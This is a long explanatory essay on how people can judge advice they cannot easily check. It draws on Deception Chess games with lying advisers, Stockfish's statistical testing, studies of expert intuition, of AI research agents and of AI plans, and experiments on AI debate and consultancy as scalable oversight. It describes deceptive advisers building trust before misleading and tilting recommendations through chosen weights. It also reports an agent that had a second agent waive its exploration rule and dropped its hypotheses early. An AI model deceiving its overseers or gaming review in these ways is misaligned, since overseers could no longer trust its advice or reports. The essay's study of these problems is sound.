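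The second game does suggest one way a larger gap could hurt. The advisers could hardly discuss lines of more than a move or two with Max, so they argued from general principles. A liar can find a principle to support almost any move, and Conor struggled to show that his principles were the relevant ones.

### Playing it out, and looking back

Several people who commented on the games thought chess made the player's task too easy. Given enough time, he could have the advisers play full games against each other from the current position and copy the winner's next move. A dishonest adviser could win such a game only by playing well, so the player would get good moves whether or not the winner was honest.

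Zane would have forbidden playing out moves before choosing one, because nobody can try out a real plan several times first. One commenter replied that this is hard to forbid, because advisers can do it just by arguing. If one adviser says that a rook move loses a rook to a knight, another answers that a queen move then wins, and the first finds a defence, they have already played several moves of the game. The commenter suggested limiting each adviser to one recommendation and perhaps one answer to a question. Short time limits would also help, but Max found that they make every other kind of checking harder.

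Another objection was that a chess player sees how earlier advice turned out. After the pawn advance on move 17 went wrong, Alex noted who had recommended it. The councillor decides about the bridges only once, so has no earlier advice to judge by. To remove the chess player's advantage, a commenter proposed asking players about a single move in a position where strong players agree and weak ones are unsure.

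It is fair to allow hindsight when the real adviser also gives frequent advice with quick results, as a weather forecaster does. But hindsight helped Alex less than one might expect. Aphyer had a good record from mostly telling the truth, and a patient liar would want the same record before an important decision.

Alex's account is the best evidence for the opposite conclusion. He asked whether each suggested move left him better off than the alternatives, and didn't try to work out who was lying. He found judging moves much easier than thinking of good ones himself. The advisers suggested many moves that he recognised as good but would not otherwise have considered. He took agreement among all three as a strong sign that a move was good, and he avoided positions that looked risky.

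This matters because many plans for supervising advanced AI assume that people can judge work they couldn't have produced. Alex thought his experience supported that assumption but doubted that it would hold with a much larger gap in ability. On move 30, Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simpler ending that he thought was winning. Everyone found the sacrifice suspicious, and Alex turned it down. His caution didn't matter against Komodo, but a reviewer who rejects whatever looks strange will also reject some of the best advice.

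A related exercise on the same forum, *AI debate*, shows how judging can fail even when the player may ask questions. A forum member wrote the parts of a truthful and a deceptive chess AI and invited readers to choose between their moves. In one position, White's evaluation was +2 after advancing the h-pawn one square and −2 after advancing it two. One reader questioned both advisers about several lines and chose the two-square advance, about 75 per cent confident in the adviser who had recommended it. The reader had prepared traps around a knight move by Black but never asked the truthful adviser about the pawn capture that refuted the advance. In a position tried earlier, the same reader at first leaned towards the better move, but couldn't follow the long line supporting it, took this as a sign of deceit, and switched to the other move.

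These results come from only one reader, and the position with the long line was a poor test because its two moves were close in strength. But the reader made both mistakes where the consequences had become too hard to work out unaided. Alex, with weaker advisers and a weak opponent, seldom faced consequences that hard to work out.

He also had the advantage that everyone in the discussion, including the liars, meant the same thing by a better position. The councillor's adviser may not need to lie. If he privately favours the charge, he can report all six scores correctly and still tilt the result towards it by choosing weights of 40, 20 and 40 instead of 35, 20 and 45. Hardly anyone would call those weights unreasonable. She can make this harder by having the council agree on the weights and scales before he scores the plans. Councillors may want to change their minds once they see what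 they would be giving up, but they would have to do so openly. To tilt the result himself, the adviser would have to falsify a score, and she can ask someone else to check the accident figures.

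## What changes when a plan cannot be tried out first?

The councillor can have someone check last year's accident figures, but nobody has figures for her city with two bridges closed. A chess player who is unsure about a move can play it out repeatedly. She would need several hundred games to confirm a small improvement, which suggests how little the councillor will learn from carrying out her scheme once.

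### Counting the games

Suppose a programmer has changed an engine and wants to know whether the new version is stronger. If the change did nothing, the new version will win about half of the games that aren't drawn. If the change helped, the new version might win 55 per cent of them.

Chance alone moves the score around. Over n games between equal players, the share of wins has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is roughly how far it typically strays from one half. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, so they wait for a score at least 1.96 standard deviations away from 50 per cent. They also want a good chance, usually 80 per cent, of noticing a difference that does exist. For that, the stronger version's true score must lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the line, and its own standard deviation is √(0.55 × 0.45)/√n, or 0.497/√n.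 The five percentage points between the two versions have to cover both distances:

0.05 = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497)/√n

So √n is about 28, and n is about 780. The same formula works for other differences.

| True score of the stronger version | Decisive games needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | about 19,600 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 47 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. Large differences show up quickly, and far fewer than 780 trials would show that a bridge can't carry lorries. When the difference is small, the better version can easily lose a short match. A version that wins 55 per cent of decisive games in the long run will win fewer than ten out of 20 about a quarter of the time. A single game provides almost no evidence. Someone who initially thinks 50 and 55 per cent are equally likely, and then sees the new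 version win once, should raise the probability of 55 per cent from one half to about 52 per cent.

The councillor's results will be noisy too. Suppose, to use invented figures, that serious accidents in the centre average 20 a year and closing the bridges would reduce them to 15. Even if the closure did nothing, chance would produce 15 accidents or fewer in about one year out of six. By the same standards as before, she would need nearly six years of counts to detect the improvement, and she would have to assume that nothing else affected accidents during that time. Councils also tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better whatever they do.

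### How Stockfish's developers test a change

Stockfish's developers deal with much smaller differences than this every day. They have no list of correct moves to check a change against, so they have the new version play the current one on computers lent by volunteers. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* sets out the procedure. The first games give each side ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. A change that passes goes on to games six times as long. If it passes again, the maintainers review it, and they may still reject it, for instance because it adds a lot of code for a tiny gain.

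The developers use a sequential test, in which the number of games depends on the results. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* recommends this kind of test for reaching a verdict as quickly as possible. As results come in, the system compares how well they fit two assumptions, roughly that the change helps by a small, fixed amount and that it doesn't help at all. It stops once the results are about 19 times as likely under one assumption as under the other. Obviously bad changes therefore fail early, and most of the computing goes to close cases.

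The set amount is small. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the short games test for a gain of two rating points against no gain. On the ordinary rating scale, a two-point gain raises an even score to about 50.3 per cent. This figure is approximate because Stockfish adjusts the scale for its tests. A 55 per cent score would correspond to a gain of 35 points, and Stockfish 19 as a whole gained at most 44 over its predecessor.

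One developer needed 38,008 short games and 91,232 longer ones to establish that removing a small, seemingly unnecessary piece of the evaluation did no appreciable harm. In *SPRT questions*, a post on a chess programming forum, Blass quotes a test that was still undecided after 233,707 games, although the new version had won 856 more games than it had lost.

For version 15, Stockfish's developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion test games in a year. The people proposing these changes understand chess programs well and presumably had a reason for each one, yet more than 98 per cent were rejected. Many were probably variations on the same idea, so the figure exaggerates how often the developers were wrong. Still, a reviewer who had to choose among the changes by judging only the reasons for them would have adopted many useless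 ones.

The Stockfish project also tells contributors never to test several ideas together, because the gain from a good idea can hide the loss from a bad one. Real plans nearly always combine several measures. If a city closes two bridges, buys new buses and retimes forty sets of lights in the same spring, and traffic falls, nobody can tell which measure caused the drop, because the city can't repeat that spring without, say, the buses.

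### What experience teaches a reviewer

Perhaps an experienced reviewer can do without all this testing. A grandmaster often sees a good move at once, and an engineer who has worked on city traffic for thirty years may have a similar feeling about a road closure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when such feelings deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition misleads people, including experts, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree but were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

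They concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to give reliable signs of what is coming, and a person who has had enough chance to learn those signs through long practice, with feedback "that is both rapid and unequivocal". Chess meets these conditions. By the estimates they cite, a master spends about 10,000 hours acquiring the skill and learns to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Some hospital wards also meet the conditions. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it, though at first they couldn't say how they knew.

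Political forecasting offers much less. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study, in which experts predicted political and economic events years ahead and did no better than untrained newspaper readers. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision-making exists but emerges only under conditions researchers can specify.

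Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century physician often had intuitions about which patients on his ward would soon develop typhoid, and he checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so his examinations spread the disease and made his predictions come true. A reviewer who cuts the budget of every plan she distrusts could similarly become sure of her own judgement, because the cuts themselves might make those plans fail.

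She also cannot go by how confident she feels. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could tell how well the candidate would do. The training school's results showed that his assessments were close to worthless, but the feeling persisted. The two authors also warn that people can be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another. An engineer finds out within a week whether a new bus timetable works. Her success with timetables can make her confident about their effect on shops, which she may not hear about until ten years later, mixed up with the effects of everything else.

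Reviewing is also a limited way to learn, because the councillor sees results only from the plans she approves. The plans she rejects are not carried out, so she never finds out which of her refusals were mistakes.

### Research ideas rated before and after the work

Researchers can measure how well experts judge research plans in advance by having some experts rate an idea before anyone has worked on it and others rate the result. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with 43 ideas for research on language models, mostly new ways of wording prompts. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, generated the other 24. In an earlier study by the same group, expert reviewers rated the AI's ideas above those of the human experts.

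In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. The organisers assigned the ideas at random from topics each researcher was willing to work on, without revealing whether a person or an AI had written them. The researchers could change details of the experiments, such as the choice of test data, but not the central method. They each spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from, and each project received four or five reviews.

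| Rating from 1 to 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The human ideas' ratings for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed, while their overall rating fell by 0.63 points. The AI ideas' ratings fell by 1.05 to 1.98 points on all four measures. The difference between the human and AI declines was statistically significant on every measure and largest for excitement, at 1.84 points.

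The human ideas had higher final ratings, but the evidence for that lead is weaker than the evidence for the fall. When Si and colleagues counted each project once, chance could explain the difference. The difference was statistically significant on most ratings only when they counted all 181 reviews separately, and reviews of the same paper are not independent.

Another result may matter more to someone who has to approve plans. Si and colleagues calculated how well an idea's first rating predicted its later one, on a scale where 1 means perfectly and 0 means not at all. For the overall rating, the correlation was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. These figures are rough because there were so few ideas, and disagreement among reviewers would pull them towards zero even if the first group had judged fairly well. But there is hardly any sign that the experts could tell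 from the proposals which projects would turn out best.

The written comments help explain why. Before the experiments were run, reviewers often assumed success and wrote that a project would be exciting if it showed a clear improvement. Afterwards they could see whether it did. They also noticed missing comparisons with older methods and high running costs, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

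Reviewers had given some of the AI ideas credit for steps that researchers did not carry out. One idea proposed that native speakers of several languages judge the results, which a reviewer called a possible major contribution. The researcher used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for this. Si and colleagues found six such cases, all among the AI ideas. When they left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further, so these cases explain only a small part of the difference. Another AI proposal called for a dataset that does not exist.

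The study covers one narrow kind of research and a model that is now old. Of the 66 people who signed up, 23 dropped out, nearly all for personal reasons. But the study has an advantage over ordinary experience because the organisers assigned ideas at random, so they got results even for proposals that a sensible reviewer would have rejected. Getting results for 43 ideas took about 4,400 hours of skilled work, whereas Stockfish's volunteers only have to leave their computers running.

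### Research by AI agents, marked by people who knew the question

People did the work in the study by Si and colleagues, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents do all of it. It took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and graphics processors for experiments to produce a paper on each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then marked the results as they would a conference submission.

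They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents managed the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing their computing set-up when it crashed. Their first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own first attempts. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and settled for whatever was left. One agent discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours. With more than four days left, it committed to arguing that the kind of solution it had looked for could not exist, which the original author called "a huge leap".

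The game calculation shows the problem with relying on small tests. A programmer who tested each engine change over 20 games and rejected any that won fewer than half would reject a quarter of the changes that would win 55 per cent of games in the long run. The agents had the time and money for larger tests, and used less than half of their budget for the model.

Both agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it found many of the faults that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the AI reviewers are good judges, since both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about both.

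The human marks have weaknesses too. The markers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Some of the study's organisers are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which they disclose as a possible bias. The organisers repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found many of the same failures, though that agent did find realistic data. The original authors' marks still cover only two papers from one model, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

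Before the runs, the organisers asked twelve collaborators what would happen. The typical estimate was a 30 per cent chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak recommendation to accept. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical trouble expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one. So people who work on AI research and policy were broadly right to doubt the outcome, but most expected the technical work to fail, and it went well. If they had reviewed the plan, they might have spent their effort on safeguards for the computing and not examined the choice of data.

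Even the finished papers took experts to judge. A novice at Go can count the score of a finished game, but to see that these papers had failed, Kirgis and colleagues turned to people who had spent months on the same questions. Few reviewers of a real plan will have spent months on the questions it addresses.

### Proofs and programs

Some work outside games is still easy to check. For example, Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Someone writes the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language, and the program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This works whether a mathematician or an AI wrote the proof, and even if nobody understands it.

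The theorem itself needs more care, because Lean checks what someone wrote, which may not be what they meant. In Lean's arithmetic of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose a council wants proof that its income minus its spending will never fall below zero. If the formal statement treats both amounts as natural numbers, Lean will accept a valid proof that covers every possible budget, even one where spending exceeds income, so the council can't use the proof to rule out a deficit.

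This division of labour now matters on a large scale. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model that is not yet public, many of them with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A mathematician can trust one of those proofs without following it if she checks that the formal theorem and the definitions behind it match the claim in the manuscript. The theorem and definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so this saves her a great deal of work. She has no such shortcut for the results without a formal version, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports OpenAI's warning that those could contain errors.

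Software allows a looser check. A programmer can run new code as often as she likes and check the results against a set of tests. If the new code fails, she can restore the old version exactly, which a city can't do after closing a bridge. But somebody has to write the tests, and they are a proxy for what the users want.

SWE-bench Verified, a popular measure of AI coding ability, relied on such tests. It gives a model real faults from open-source software to repair, then runs tests on the repaired code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 per cent of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require an error message in exact words that the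 task never mentioned. The audited problems made up 27.6 per cent of the collection and were the most likely to be flawed, so the rate for the whole collection may be far lower. But even if every other problem was sound, about one in six problems in the collection had faulty tests.

Anyone who had relied on these tests would have rejected good work. Tests can also pass bad work, because they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. A program that calculates bus fares may pass every test and still overcharge people whose journeys run past midnight. Repeating the tests won't reveal the error, because every run leaves out the same case.

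### Trying part of the plan

The councillor has no tool that can check a bridge plan the way Lean checks a proof. She can run a pilot, closing one bridge for three months and measuring what happens. Pilots catch gross errors well. If lorries can't make the turn on the diversion, she will know by the first afternoon.

The councillor may well miss effects that take longer than three months to appear. Stockfish's developers face a similar problem, because some changes help mainly in long games. Zenmastur, in *Maximum ELO gain per test game played?*, quotes a post in which Blass explains that the developers set a more lenient standard for short games at the time to avoid rejecting such changes. The councillor could likewise treat a disappointing pilot as grounds for a longer one. The opposite error is harder to guard against. A scheme may look good for three months because the shops it will eventually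 ruin can still draw on their savings.

A pilot can also mislead when its conditions differ from those of the full plan. Stockfish asks contributors who claim to have made the program faster to confirm it on several machines, because a change that speeds it up on one computer sometimes slows it down on another. Similarly, closing a quiet bridge in August is a poor guide to closing a busy one in December. And if the city closes only one bridge, drivers can use the other, so the councillor learns little about what they will do when both are shut.

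A pilot is likely to miss rare harms. Suppose the closure would seriously delay an ambulance on one day in 200. A 60-day pilot would have a 74 per cent chance of including no such day. The councillor could then truthfully report that no ambulance was seriously delayed, even though the city should expect one or two such delays over a full year.

A city can come closer to Stockfish's method when a plan consists of many small actions that it can repeat. The traffic department could switch forty junctions between old and new light timings week by week, in random order, and compare the queues. It would collect hundreds of results in a few months. The results wouldn't be fully independent, because cars leaving one junction soon arrive at the next, but they would be much better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison.

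When even a pilot is impossible, the councillor can ask for steps that the city can undo. Being able to undo a step limits the damage if somebody notices that the plan isn't working, but it doesn't help her find that out. Undoing a step also seldom restores everything. If the city reopens a bridge after two years, the bus company may have sold its spare vehicles, and a shop that closed will probably stay closed. Some actions, such as publishing a secret, can't be undone at all. And because the city can't reverse harm that nobody notices until it is too late, she should ask how soon each kind of damage would show as well as whether the city could repair it.

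Approval in stages, like the month-by-month approval of the traffic-light settings, combines these ideas. The Stockfish project similarly runs short games, which take less computing time, before long ones, and leaves the final decision to people. Staged approval works best when problems show early. KataGo's estimates of its chances often stayed high until just before it lost its ring of stones, so a reviewer who approved each move based on those estimates would have kept approving.

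Stages can also hide a gradual decline. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one of the original authors observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The agent was honest in discarding each hypothesis, and someone who saw only that step might well have approved it. To notice the decline, a reviewer has to compare the current plan with the first one as well as the previous one.

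It also matters who decides that a stage is complete. Kirgis and colleagues tried to make their agents explore for 48 hours before writing anything, but let a second AI agent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

Before the first stage, the councillor can run Klein's premortem exercise. The people involved imagine that the plan has gone ahead and been a disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down why. Kahneman and Klein recommend it because people think of more objections when they assume the plan has failed, and because people tend to stop voicing doubts once their organisation has committed to a plan. The exercise can reveal only failures that someone present can imagine, so it won't help with a mechanism none of them knows about.

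She can use the answers to write down, in advance, which results would make the city stop. Stockfish's developers set the limits of a test before the first game, so nobody can move them when a favourite idea is losing. The councillor needs measures that would change noticeably within a stage. If someone at the premortem feared that buses would get stuck at the far end of the closed bridge, a few weeks of bus times will show whether they do. Three months of counts will reveal very little if the fear was of more accidents, and she will have to decide whether to continue without knowing if they have increased.

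## Do explanations and debates help people judge advice outside games?

When a pilot proves little, the councillor has to rely on what people tell her. She can ask her adviser to explain his plan, or ask a second adviser to argue against it. Researchers have tested both outside games, usually by having an AI recommend an answer that a person then accepts or replaces with their own.

Explanations have seldom produced the hoped-for complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the advice is correct.

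### A path through a maze

Suppose an AI says a maze has a way through and draws a path. A person can trace the path in a few seconds, and if it never crosses a wall, the AI is right. Without the drawing, she would have to solve the maze herself or trust the answer. If the path does cross a wall, the AI has made a mistake, but there may still be another way through.

Most explanations that researchers have tested instead show which features of a case influenced the AI, for example by highlighting words. Fok and Weld compare two cases that look alike on the screen. In the first, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, which settles the question. In the second, an AI judges a film review to be favourable and highlights the praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible.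 Even if the highlights accurately reflect what the AI relied on, a reader can't tell from them that its answer is wrong.

An obviously bad reason also doesn't prove that the advice is wrong. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor knows something has gone wrong. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to read the scan from scratch.

Fok and Weld list 29 tests from earlier studies. By their account, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer in 24 of them. In 21 of those 24, the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three, the team did better than either member alone, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence. In the remaining five tests, including one with mazes, the explanation allowed verification, and the team did better than either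 member alone.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, already knowing the published results. The five successes also come from mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, while many of the failures come from predicting things like income or whether a defendant will reoffend. No explanation can let someone verify from a file what a defendant will do next year. The type of task may therefore account for much of the difference.

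Psychologists have found something similar in groups of people working on puzzles whose solution anyone can recognise once they see it. One member with the right answer is enough to persuade the others. Questions of taste or value have no such solution, so the group can only try to agree. The councillor's choice between bus passengers and shopkeepers is a question of this kind.

### Three exits and an engine's line

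An engine's line that ends in a forced mate is an explanation a person can check, much like the path through the maze. A line that ends in a score of +0.9 is more like a path that stops short of the exit. Fok and Weld expect that even 90 per cent of a path would help, because it leaves the person less to work out.

But a reviewer usually wants to know whether a plan is the best one available, not just whether it can work. Fok and Weld imagine asking an AI which of a maze's three exits is nearest. The AI names one and draws the path to it. They conjecture that this drawing would not help much, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. They did not test either idea.

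The second drawing would still require some trust. A person can count the steps in each path, but she can't easily see whether a shorter path leads to the same exit. An AI that favoured the first exit could draw a needlessly long path to the second. A chess player can protect herself against this by entering her own move and having an engine look for a better continuation. The councillor can ask for forecasts of both the charge and the closure, but the same adviser produces both.

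### When to accept advice that nobody can check

Many researchers call a person's reliance on an AI appropriate if she accepts its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They object that she can't know the outcome when she decides. Two loan applicants may have identical files, and the AI may predict that both will repay. If the bank lends to both and only one repays, its reliance was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other by this standard, although nobody could have told the cases apart.

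They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should accept advice when she can expect the AI to do better than she would. If she has been right 60 per cent of the time and the AI 99.999 per cent, she should accept its answer when she is unsure. That decision is sensible even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

Neither standard measures how well the team performs. Suppose an AI labels pictures correctly only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let anyone see when it is right. Avery, who gets 80 per cent right alone, accepts the correct labels and labels the other pictures unaided. Avery's accuracy with the AI is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent. Blake, who gets 50 per cent right alone, reaches 55 per cent in the same way. Both have almost perfect outcome-graded reliance.

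By the strategy standard, a club player should usually play Stockfish's move even when she can't see the point of it. She can make exceptions for types of position where she knows engines go wrong, such as fortresses. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow.

The councillor will find this standard harder to apply. She would need to know how often she and the adviser have each been right about similar schemes, but she has approved few bridge closures. A good record can also mislead her, since the liars in Deception Chess began by giving good advice. She also has to consider how much harm each adviser's mistakes would do, as well as how often they occur.

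### Six plans, three of them flawed

A step-by-step plan should be easier to check than highlighted words, because the reader can compare each step with what she asked for. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an AI agent built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was old by then. The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and some could do neither.

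Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws. The table covers the 127 people who could not edit the plans, so they all judged the same six. The last column gives the results for those who also could not intervene in the execution.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct result without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Paying off a credit card | flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
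| Booking a television repair | flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | correct | 94–97% | 95% |
| Booking flights | correct | 84–87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 6% |

People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the correct ones. They judged 50 or 51 per cent of the plans correctly, about the same as if they had trusted every plan.

Some of the flaws were hard to recognise. The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one exchange out. The participants' tutorial covered this rule, but the plan reads well as ordinary English. He and colleagues counted the credit card plan as flawed, although it usually worked. The Japan plan was correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, so a participant who distrusted the plan was counted as wrong despite correctly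 predicting the likely result. The currency plan is the clearest failure of review, because it never worked and at least 80 per cent of people trusted it.

Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate for the currency exchanges from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent. But people also damaged correct plans, and the success rate for the alarms fell from around 90 per cent to around 80. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

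Checking each action during execution helped most with the trip to Japan, the only task on which it made a statistically significant difference. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, the success rate rose from 6 to 23 per cent. Participants who checked each action could see which itinerary the agent had chosen and object to it. A specific hotel on a specific date is plausibly easier to judge than a step that reads "select an itinerary". In the simulation, a participant lost no more than a five-pence bonus for a wrong result.

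### Prompting people to look harder

Perhaps the participants could have found more flaws if something had made them stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a city council meeting. Each person saw a plan and a draft that followed it, both written by an AI. Three of the five plans contained one plausible planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

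Before giving a final verdict, one group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a fourth did neither. The researchers then read each person's written comments to see whether they had noticed the planted error.

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who asked "what if" accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no question. Yet participants found the what-if question more helpful.

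The paper's second analysis, which adjusts for differences among people and tasks, exactly reverses the order of the four groups, making people who looked for assumptions the least accurate. The tasks with planted errors also change from harder to easier. Both reversals would occur if the researchers had accidentally coded right answers as wrong in that analysis, but the paper does not explain them. Until they are explained, the advantage of looking for assumptions remains uncertain.

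The what-if question is much like a chess player's habit of trying another move. The player can see the result on the board, but the people in this study could only imagine it. That might be why the question helped them so little, although Ghosh and colleagues did not test this.

Spreadsheets are closer to chess because an agent can carry out part of a plan on them and show the result. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) examines a tool that does this so users can evaluate a plan at intermediate stages. Showing how the steps connect may also help. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people reviewed an agent's finished work either as a chat log or as a diagram of the workflow. In one task, the agent read a list of existing product reviews but didn't use it to filter out old ones before updating a spreadsheet. The mistake was hard to notice in the finished spreadsheet, but the diagram showed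 that nothing connected the two steps.

### One adviser or two

Debate was originally proposed in the hope that an opponent would point out flaws in a plan that people might miss on their own. Researchers have compared it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to believe it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, compared debate with consultancy on 128 questions from each of nine sets. Language models played every part, including the judge, which was usually weaker than the advisers. The judges were more accurate with debate on every type of task. But the researchers told the single adviser in consultancy to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat.

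In a fairer version, the adviser chose which answer to defend. On questions without images where the judge had the same information as the adviser, the adviser chose correctly 84 per cent of the time. A judge who always agreed would also be right 84 per cent of the time, so judges could do better only by catching the adviser's mistakes. With a single adviser, judges caught few mistakes and found wrong answers about as convincing as right ones. They were much better at catching mistakes when an opponent argued the other side, but they also rejected somewhat more of the right answers.

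Debate looked less impressive when compared with a judge answering the question alone. It clearly helped when the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see, but a judge who could read the article did better still. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate helped little or not at all. Similarly, a debate about the bridges could help the councillor by telling her about a report she hadn't read, without making her better at judging the reports she had read.

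The few experiments with human judges have also had mixed results. According to a summary by Kenton and colleagues, the earliest studies found that short debates about a text did not make human judges significantly more accurate. A later study found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. The 2024 study of more persuasive language models reported better results with both human and AI judges, but mainly on questions about a text that the judge couldn't read.

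### What a critic has to offer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without the hidden text. One model solved a problem and defended its solution. Another copy of the same model acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed and why. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The study compared this setup with a single adviser defending its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

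The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. If 70 per cent of solutions are right, a judge who approves everything is right 70 per cent of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41. In the table, a gain of 14 points means a rise of 0.14. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem instead of summarising what it had been told. For the programming tasks, these shares come from samples.

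| Adviser and critic | Judge | Problems the judge can solve alone | Gain from debate | Judge checked, single adviser | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% of puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% of puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% of programs | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% of programs | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
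| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% of programs | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges, but the last two results are indistinguishable from no effect. The gain for the large Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight but benefited as much as judges that were far better at their own tasks.

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. Since both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

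The successful critics gave the judge something small to check, such as an input on which a program fails or a grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule for a puzzle. A judge who couldn't have solved the problem can still check a single input or grid. This agrees with Fok and Weld's argument, although they were writing about explanations of why an answer is right.

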